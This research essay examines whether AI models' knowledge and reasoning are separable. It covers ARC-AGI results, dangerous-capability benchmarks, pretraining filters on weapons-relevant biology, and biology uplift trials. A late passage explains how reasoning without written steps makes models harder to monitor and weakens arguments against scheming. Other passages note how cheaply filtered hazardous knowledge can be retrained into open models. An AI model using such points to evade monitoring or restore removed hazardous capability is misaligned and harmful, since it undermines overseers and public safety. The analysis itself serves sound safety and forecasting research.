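GPT-4's scores of 8 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning would be a very unusual combination in a person, because people who know a lot usually also reason well. By this measure, the gap between the two abilities can be much larger in a model than in a person. Most of the improvement in reasoning relative to knowledge came between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI introduced reasoning training. This timing matches the ADeLe results.

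The table exaggerates the contrast. General knowledge could rise by only 2 points because GPT-4 already scored 8 out of 10. CHC theory also counts reading, writing and mathematical knowledge as largely acquired. Adding those scores to general knowledge gives a crystallized total of 18 out of 30 for GPT-4 and 29 for the later model, so both abilities improved a great deal. A comparison of two models from one company, more than two years apart, can't show what caused either improvement.

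The knowledge score also measures almost nothing relevant to weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues limit it to what most well-educated people know, such as the main goals of the Congress of Vienna, so a model could get full marks without knowing anything about growing a virus.

### Whether human tests transfer to models

Critics often object that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further and calls the use of CHC theory on language models a category error. Reddy reports results for eight models on questions testing fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing. Software checked whether each answer exactly matched the expected one, and a language model judged whether it was correct in substance. The two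 sets of scores correlated at only 0.175.

This is evidence about scoring methods, but only weak evidence about whether CHC theory applies to AI. If the expected answer is "Paris" and the model answers in a full sentence, exact-match scoring marks it wrong even though the model knows the answer. A person who answered that way would also be marked wrong.

Reddy's results on crystallized knowledge are also inconsistent. The abstract gives exact-match accuracy as both near zero and 100 per cent. In the detailed results, every model scores 100 per cent on exact match but only 25 to 62 per cent from the judge. Reddy's Paris example shows the reverse, with the exact match failing and the judge approving. An error in the scoring software seems a more likely explanation than an alien form of intelligence.

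Reddy calculates that the probability of eight models all getting perfect scores by chance is about 1 in 10¹²⁰. This assumes that the models answer by tossing a coin, but they would also all get perfect scores if they knew the answers. On the fluid reasoning questions, the two scoring methods correlated at 0.685, which is reasonable agreement.

There is better evidence for a milder objection. A human test shows whether a model can do the tasks in it, but we may not be able to infer that the model can do everything else a person with the same score could do. When Ilić and Gignac sorted benchmarks into four CHC abilities, the division did not fit the scores of 591 models. Zhou and colleagues do not assume that people and AI systems share a structure of abilities. They count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could demand one without the other.

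### Puzzles designed to make knowledge useless

The ARC-AGI tests instead require as little knowledge as possible. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition, the puzzles assume only ideas that children acquire before about age four, such as what an object is and how to count.

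*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, puts AI performance on the first version of the ARC test below 20 per cent until 2024. People average about 75 per cent.

Even with knowledge removed, the puzzles tested more than reasoning. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) broke the rules down into single operations and wrote 100 puzzles for each. GPT-4o solved 98 per cent of the puzzles that required changing a shape's colour but only 13 per cent of those that required moving a shape. On smaller grids, it solved 28 per cent of the moving puzzles. The rule is the same on a small grid, so some of the failures probably came from trouble keeping track of a picture written out as rows of numbers.

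ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with the games described earlier, which come without instructions.

*ARC-AGI-3* uses a scoring method that rewards efficient learning. For each completed level, it divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent, so a model with a very low score may still have completed some levels.

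### From under 1 to 79 per cent

After the launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports. Eight months later, the best score in the standard setup was 79 per cent.

| Model | When | Score, standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% |
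| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Summer | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 79% |

The two November scores come from posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026): *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that scores tripled when it let the model keep its reasoning and summarize earlier turns. Strands Agents reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its own software raised Opus 5's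 score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. ARC Prize replied to OpenAI, correctly, that fair comparisons need a common setup. But if the same model can score both 30 and nearly 100 per cent, the lower score partly measures how well a model keeps notes.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks fluid ability. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can finish, even though it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open mathematical problem with no known solution to look up.

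### Reasoning, practice or costly search

A rise from under 1 to 79 per cent could mean models have become better at reasoning about new things. It could also mean they have practised the format, or that they try so many possibilities that one eventually works.

Costly search was once a good explanation for high ARC-AGI scores. An early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 per puzzle. About a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the same score at $0.49 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). On ARC-AGI-2, more spending still brought a higher score in December 2025. ARC Prize reported 37.6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54 per cent at $30 per puzzle for a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers.

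On ARC-AGI-3 the relationship is roughly the reverse. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup, the highest reasoning setting scored 62.7 per cent and cost $26,098. With reasoning set to "none", the model scored 35.2 per cent and cost $49,791, nearly twice as much. With OpenAI's software and the highest setting, it took about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, far fewer than a system would need if it found its way by trying everything.

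The model is still expensive compared with people. Even if the $26,098 had covered all of the roughly 150 games in the benchmark, it would come to about $174 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. The model also still uses some search. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model wrote tools for each game, including search programs and a maze solver. But it had to work out a game's rules before it could write a program to search for the solution.

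Practice is harder to rule out, and it has clearly helped on the earlier tests. In 2024 it seemed to help little. Wu and colleagues gave a small Llama model extra training on ARC puzzles, and its score rose only from 5 to 9 per cent. But the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 relied on practice. NVIDIA says the team generated many artificial puzzles in advance and trained small models on them. According to ARC Prize, the team scored 24.0 per cent at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, when much larger general-purpose models were not far ahead.

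General-purpose models have also been exposed to ARC's format. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green in its written reasoning on a puzzle. ARC's pictures show 3 as green, but the model had been given only numbers.

Varying a puzzle without changing its rule can reveal shallow practice. In *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate new versions of 36 puzzles, such as by moving a shape anywhere from 1 to 30 squares. A solver that understands the rule should manage any distance. The models of early 2025 did worse as the puzzles became more complex and failed on the hardest group, which required ideas from physics such as gravity and reflection. Longer versions give a model more chances to make mistakes, so a falling score doesn't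 prove that it never understood the rule.

The launch of ARC-AGI-3 was a test of this kind. Models that could solve a good share of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored under 1 per cent when the format changed. If their earlier gains had come entirely from general reasoning, more of those gains should have carried over. Part of the drop came from the squared scoring and from the standard setup, which did not keep the models' reasoning between actions. But ARC Prize also recorded models mistaking new games for familiar ones, which suggests that the change of format mattered too.

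Something similar may be true of the gains since March. The games used for scoring are not public, so models can't have memorized their solutions, but developers have had months to train on games like them and don't disclose whether they did. Models can also apply a practised skill to an unfamiliar task. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry by a team called Tufa Labs in which a small open model treated each game as a programming problem.

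GPT-6 Astra's notes are the best evidence that more than practice is involved. The model invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and what to do next. It may have learned the habit of taking such notes in training, but it had to work out their content from the game itself. So search explains little of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, which most plausibly reflects a mixture of fluid ability and well-practised methods of exploring. The scores don't show how much each contributed. First-day results on the next new format would be more informative than further gains on ARC-AGI-3.

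### What dangerous-capability tests demand

A demand profile of a test for dangerous capabilities would show forecasters whether to track a model's knowledge or its reasoning, but nobody appears to have published one. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists 20 benchmarks, which cover law, medicine, mathematics and other ordinary subjects.

ChemLLMBench is probably the closest to testing a dangerous capability, because it includes working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients needed to make it. Its tasks require, on average, level 4.0 for formal science knowledge, 3.2 for spatial reasoning and 3.1 for identifying relevant information. If planning the synthesis of a chemical weapon requires similar abilities, recall won't be enough. But the benchmark uses ordinary molecules, and planning a synthesis is only part of making a weapon.

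In computer security, the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) classifies the 200 questions in one test, CTI-Reasoning, by the kind of thinking they require, and counts 96 per cent of them as reasoning-intensive. This classification is much cruder than an ADeLe profile, and the test's own developers made it. They also based the questions on public catalogues of software weaknesses and attack patterns, which a model may have absorbed in training.

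Rating the existing tests should be feasible, since the ADeLe rubrics are public. However, commercial models may refuse hazardous questions, and OpenAI's filters blocked some questions even in Zhou and colleagues' ordinary collection. A laboratory could instead use DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can run privately and which agreed with the human raters almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83 against 0.86). Long tasks in which a model uses tools would need new rubrics.

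Until someone does this, the format of a test is the best clue. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, and Scale Labs describes it as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, cautions that a higher score on WMDP's chemistry section doesn't show that a model can use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, lists the Virology Capabilities Test with WMDP under "Knowledge (Formal and Tacit)". The test looks more like a test of reasoning, because it asks how to fix problems in laboratory work, but the answers can also come from tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that experts seldom write down. Someone who has seen an experiment fail in the same way can often diagnose the problem from memory, while someone else would have to reason it out.

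A high score may require neither absorbed knowledge nor novel reasoning. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that some tests of models that work with genetic sequences can be solved with simple statistics, such as how often each chemical letter occurs in a stretch of DNA. It also notes that written tests may not predict success in a laboratory.

In newer tests, models carry out tasks instead of answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives a model biological tasks and tools, and recommends using software to check the files the model produces. In capture-the-flag security challenges, a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review, warns against comparing results from different security benchmarks, because the tasks, the software around the model and the definition of success vary. For example,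 the developer Simon Willison lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym.

METR tests autonomy by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete half the time. ADeLe's volume scale measures almost the same thing, but ADeLe treats it as separate from ability, because ten easy sums take longer than one without requiring better arithmetic. A longer time horizon could therefore come from better reasoning or from fewer slips in routine work. Either would be enough for an attacker who wants to leave an AI system running unattended.

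The last column of the table is a judgement based on each test's format. "Knowledge" in that column means stored information. Practised skill is also crystallized ability, and none of these formats can rule it out. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberMetric, the test of security knowledge.

| Field | Test | Format | What its authors say it measures | Could knowledge alone give a high score? |
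|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry, cyber | WMDP | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | Hazardous knowledge | Yes |
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | Questions about problems in laboratory work | Practical troubleshooting | Largely, if it includes practical know-how |
| Biology | ABC-Bench | Tasks with tools; software checks the files produced | Biological capabilities with harmful and beneficial uses | Unlikely |
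| Cyber | CyberMetric-2000 | 2,000 questions, with nothing to consult | Professional security knowledge | Yes |
| Cyber | CTI-Reasoning | 200 multiple-choice questions | Reasoning about weaknesses and attacks | Possibly, because the source documents are public |
| Cyber | Cybench, NYU CTF | Capture-the-flag challenges | Skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses | Only where the model has seen a solution |
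| Autonomy | METR's time horizon | Software tasks of increasing length | Length of task a model completes half the time | Unlikely |
| Autonomy | SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to large programs | Long software engineering tasks | Only where the model has seen the change |

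## Training experiments that change one ability and not the other

A test's demands show which abilities a model could be using, but not where those abilities came from. Researchers can find that out by training models that differ in only one respect, such as their training text, and comparing the results.

Training experiments give stronger evidence than correlations. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models have more hazardous knowledge, but the cause could be size, release date or spending. In an experiment, researchers choose each model's training data and keep everything else the same, so none of these can explain a difference in scores. They can also build models that developers have had little reason to build, such as a generally capable model that knows nothing about viruses.

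A single experiment may not be enough to show that two abilities are separate. Hebb's patient did well on language tests and badly on puzzles, but puzzles may just be harder, so that any brain injury would affect them first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, and call the pair a double dissociation. The equivalent for language models would be one change that lowers knowledge but not reasoning, and another that raises reasoning but not knowledge.

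### Model size against amount of data

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Training takes roughly 6 × p × t arithmetic operations, where p is the number of weights and t is the number of tokens. With 3 × 10²¹ operations, the developer could train a model with 8 billion weights on about 62 billion tokens, or a model with 1 billion weights on 500 billion tokens.

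Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best division of compute between weights and data depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion weights at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest. At each budget, they estimated which model size had the lowest error on questions that need factual knowledge, such as trivia, and which had the lowest error on programming tasks. The best size for knowledge questions was larger than the usual optimum, which developers calculate from a model's error on general text, while programming needed fewer weights and more data. The researchers found this pattern in one set of tests and confirmed it in another set they had held back.

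The mix of training data might have caused the difference, because 58 per cent of the documents were rich in facts and only 20 per cent contained code. At the smallest budget, the researchers therefore varied the share of factual documents from 22 to 85 per cent, and the share of code from 11 to 84 per cent. Increasing either share raised the best model size for the corresponding skill. But when the share of factual documents in one mix equalled the share of code in another, the best model size was still larger for knowledge questions than for coding.

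Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. Knowing one country's capital doesn't help with another's, so a model has to store each one, while a rule about how loops work applies to every program with a loop. Programming tests that covered many languages favoured larger models than tests in Python alone did. This result fits the explanation if the details of a rare language are more like isolated facts, which the researchers did not test.

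The effect is modest. The researchers judged models by their error either on web text, which behaved like the knowledge questions, or on a collection of code. At the smallest budget, the best model size differed by more than 30 per cent between the two measures. At the three largest budgets, it still differed by more than 10 per cent.

The experiment is good evidence that factual recall and programming depend on different things, but programming is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. Roberts and colleagues chose it to avoid defining reasoning, and they acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. Writing routine code is a practised skill, which psychologists would call crystallized. The researchers also measured only how much probability each model gave to a reference answer, so the models didn't have to write a working program and couldn't reason before answering. The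 result may therefore separate two kinds of crystallized ability, facts and procedures. It supports the ADeLe finding that knowledge rises mostly with model size, but it doesn't show that size matters less for solving unfamiliar problems. The check on the data mix also covers only the smallest compute budget, because repeating it at every budget would have required training well over 1,000 more models.

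### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Developers can also prevent a model from learning a subject by filtering the relevant text out of its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on a full collection of text and the others on filtered versions. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two technical terms from a list drawn from papers on the subject, which removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

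The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, after making the answers harder to guess. On the original questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while random guessing scores 25. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

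The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though some safeguards applied after pretraining lowered them slightly more. The researchers found no drop in scores on 53 other academic subjects, two tests of common sense or a reading comprehension test. General capability and hazardous knowledge are closely correlated in ordinary models, but developers can largely keep out the hazardous knowledge while preserving general capability, at least in models of this size.

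Later experiments gave much the same result with other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's ability in medicine, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while keeping its ability in the neighbouring subject of biology. Hiding only the medical passages within documents did less damage to biology than deleting whole documents, for the same loss of medicine. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

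| | Removed before training | Largest model | Result on the removed subject | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on biology relevant to weapons | 6.9 billion weights | Chance level on one version of WMDP biology | No loss observed |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text | 1.8 billion weights | About chance on two medical exams | No noticeable loss |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion weights | 36% of the usual gain from a larger model | 99% of the usual gain |

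The last row covers predicting the effects of mutations. As the unfiltered protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, their predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196 in rank correlation. The filtered models improved by only 0.071, so what they learned from other proteins only partly carried over to viruses. Most of the measured loss came from one family, the retroviruses, so the average is a poor guide to other families.

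In both studies that varied model size, filtering mattered more as models got larger. If general ability could make up for missing facts, filtering should have mattered less. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the gap was narrower for smaller models. The filtered models in both studies improved with size, but the unfiltered ones improved faster because they had the relevant data to learn from.

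These experiments are close to the test that *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* proposed, in which researchers remove a piece of knowledge and see whether the model can work it out again. The models couldn't, but they were poorly suited to the test. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model had passed 50 per cent on WMDP biology, and they did not train their models to follow instructions or to reason in steps. A leading model that reasons well might be able to reconstruct some of what a filter had removed.

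The experiments also provide only part of a double dissociation. Filtering out biology left common sense and knowledge of law and history intact, so it separated one subject from the others rather than knowledge from reasoning. For hazardous knowledge, this favours Epoch AI's "contingent" explanation of benchmark scores. To show that fluid ability is separate, the tests on which scores didn't change would have to include hard problems that the unfiltered model could solve.

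A developer probably couldn't filter out reasoning in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text, which sometimes made the models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small subset of documents, and not on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Reasoning is probably more like these tendencies, because almost every kind of writing contains examples of it.

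### When the missing information comes from outside

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

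Filtering therefore removed the facts but not the ability to use them. This result comes closer than the others to separating the two abilities directly. However, finding an answer in a passage depends more on reading comprehension than on novel reasoning. A more demanding experiment would give the model only the general principles and test whether it can reach a conclusion that none of the documents contains.

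How much protection filtering gives depends on where else the information is available. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can connect a model to a search tool can also search without the model, so the uplift from the model's searches should be small. This is convincing for a single fact in an obvious place, but less so if the user wouldn't know what to search for or if the answer depends on combining many papers. Developers that keep control of their models could also give trusted users a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

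People with a copy of a model's weights can also train the missing subject back in. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing power to reverse the filtering would cost less than $100, and they restored the lost performance of their own largest model for no more than about $80. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since creating WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000.

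### The same model with more reasoning

The other half of a double dissociation would change reasoning without changing knowledge. The simplest way to attempt this is to run the same model with and without extended reasoning. Stored knowledge stays constant because the weights are the same, although this changes how the model is used rather than how it was trained.

Extended reasoning can help a lot on difficult problems. It greatly improved GPT-5's play in the unfamiliar chess positions of Pleiss and colleagues, and GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3. But GPT-5's relative improvement was even larger in familiar positions, so extended reasoning also seems to help a model use stored knowledge. Similarly, people sometimes recall a forgotten name by going through the alphabet, which takes effort but doesn't test fluid ability.

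Scores on a hazardous-knowledge test should rise less, because a model can't reason its way to an arbitrary fact it never learned. They will probably still rise somewhat if the test is multiple-choice. Suppose a model knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options. It will score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.70. If extended reasoning lets it rule out two wrong options on each question it doesn't know, it will score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80, without knowing any more biology.

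A comparison on WMDP should therefore use versions that make guessing difficult, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, and include a separate test of multi-step laboratory problems. If extended reasoning greatly improved the laboratory answers but hardly changed the WMDP score, that would be good evidence that the two tests depend on different abilities. If both improved, an evaluator would have to find out whether the model had worked out the facts by reasoning or had only become better at retrieving them.

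Turning off extended reasoning doesn't undo reasoning training, which may have changed how a model answers even when it writes no steps. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tries to estimate how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always splits its probability equally among eight possible next tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 8. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with published weights, ranging in size from 8 billion to a trillion weights, and measured the perplexity of each one's base model, the model as it stood after pretraining.

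Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points with each later year of release. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75 per cent) would remain if pretraining stopped improving. OpenAI has proposed limiting perplexity to slow AI development, and on these figures a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

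Reasoning training is an obvious possible explanation for much of the remaining progress, but Ivanov's study is observational. It compares models that companies built in different ways, and the newer ones may have had better data for later training or more computing power when answering. The index also combines knowledge with reasoning, so part of the 6.9 points could come from facts that developers added after pretraining.

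### Reasoning without written steps

Better pretraining seems to improve a model's ability to work things out as well as its knowledge, so forecasters may not be able to track knowledge by watching pretraining and reasoning by watching later training. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), examined how well models reason when they can't write out any steps before answering. Models do this better when their base model has a lower perplexity, and some changes to the design of the network also help.

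*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence of a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and unwritten reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Wang's co-authors, makes the broader claim that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. This claim and Ivanov's finding that models improve a good deal at fixed perplexity could both be right if later training draws out abilities that pretraining created but models had not yet learned to use.

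Some of what looks like unwritten reasoning may be recall. Suppose a model immediately names the capital of the country where Mozart was born. It may have identified the country and then its capital within a single pass through the network, or it may have seen the two facts together in a biography. A model with lower perplexity has usually absorbed more of its training text, so it would do better either way. Questions that combine familiar facts in a way nobody has written down would test unwritten reasoning better.

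If the link with pretraining is real, unwritten reasoning should now be improving quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models. On a logarithmic scale, perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code, and a critic objected that recent models train more heavily on code. In Ivanov's open models, perplexity on code correlated strongly with perplexity on web text, which somewhat weakens the objection.

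Unwritten reasoning makes it harder to interpret comparisons of a model with and without extended reasoning. It may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra, running with OpenAI's software, did almost as well on ARC-AGI-3 without extended reasoning as with it. draganover's post cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers more than once and so does more computation before each token. As models get better at reasoning without writing, the gain from written steps will increasingly understate their fluid ability.

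The same development weakens the argument that poor reasoning would prevent scheming, because that argument assumed a model would have to write out its plans where overseers could read them. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Pretraining makes monitoring harder by reducing how much a model needs to write. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make it harder, by improving a model's control over what its written reasoning contains.

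### What to expect from small open models

These results matter especially for small open models. Anyone can download these models and run them on modest hardware, and their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw downloaded copies. If such models reason well but know little, tests that mostly measure knowledge will make them look safer than they are.

The experiments of Roberts and colleagues imply that a small model trained on a large amount of text loses more factual knowledge than programming skill, compared with a larger model trained with the same amount of compute. If the two models program equally well, an evaluator should therefore expect the small one to know less about, for example, pathogens. This is only a tendency, because the best model sizes for knowledge and for programming differed by only tens of per cent, so the evaluator should not assume that the small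 model lacks such knowledge.

The filtering experiments suggest that such ignorance would be a weak safeguard wherever the missing facts are easy to supply. Small models may also be the easiest to retrain. In the experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, the lost knowledge was harder to restore in larger models, and the two smallest models had recovered by the researchers' first check. These were protein models, and a language model may need more data to recover a subject. Still, someone with good data on one narrow subject could produce a small model that knows far more about it than one would expect from its size.

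Ivanov's trend implies that open models can keep improving without better pretraining. At 6.9 points a year, a model with an equally good base would gain about 14 points on Epoch AI's index in two years, roughly two thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. ADeLe's profiles also showed reasoning gains in a model with only 7 billion weights. Small models may therefore get considerably better at multi-step problems while their factual knowledge grows slowly.

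The work on unwritten reasoning suggests a limit on this. Small models usually predict text less well than large ones, so they should be worse at solving problems without writing out the steps, and they may be unable to solve some problems even with long written reasoning. Their dependence on written steps would normally make them easier to oversee, but nobody oversees a model that runs on a private computer.

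A model that reasons well but has absorbed little knowledge should be most dangerous at tasks that provide most of the facts it needs. Searching a program for security flaws is a plausible example, because the model can read the code and test its ideas by running it. Laboratory work suits such a model less, since much of the practical know-how is seldom written down, so a search tool can't retrieve it. Small open models are therefore likely to help with cyberattacks before they help much with biological weapons.

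## Randomized trials with people

Randomized trials directly measure how much a model helps people, while training experiments can show only what the model is able to do. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so any large difference in results probably comes from the model. But the usual trial gives one group the whole model, which combines the effects of its knowledge and its reasoning. To find out which helped, researchers have to look at where people got stuck, or at what changed when they limited the model in some way.

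### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial in a real biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 internet access alone and 77 internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

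Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks: measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. Together the tasks imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew what they had to achieve but had to find the methods and materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

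The main outcome was completing all three middle tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five people without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

With so few successes, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

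The secondary results lean towards some benefit from models. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025), but excluding dropouts can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

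That makes very large uplift unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* gives a sense of how much uplift would have been alarming. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test had suggested

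Many experts expected more from the models because of written tests, above all the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote its 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so guessing rarely works. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

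A model's own score doesn't measure uplift, but people who use models also do much better on such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The table shows two of the sets.

| | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
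|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Experts with the internet only | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | 41.3% |

Across all eight sets, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a slightly smaller factor. The two columns in the table are also based on only ten people, who each answered many questions and alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random.

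One of the eight sets, a long virology problem, showed no uplift. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that contained the key information, and people with models scored 53.4 per cent while people without scored 58.2. If models stop helping once people have the relevant paper, much of their help elsewhere may consist of finding and supplying knowledge. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set and some models refused to answer. Models also helped on a programming task from ABC-Bench, where recall alone is unlikely to be enough, raising the average score from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent.

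### Why the laboratory result was so much smaller

A popular explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that comes from experience. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, point out that the term covers very different things, including muscle memory, knowledge spread across a team that has worked together for years, and expert judgement that a person could put into words but usually hasn't.

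A language model can absorb the last of these from forum posts and methods sections, and results on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that models have absorbed a good deal of it. Models can't transfer muscle memory through text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that participants needed to see how things are done.

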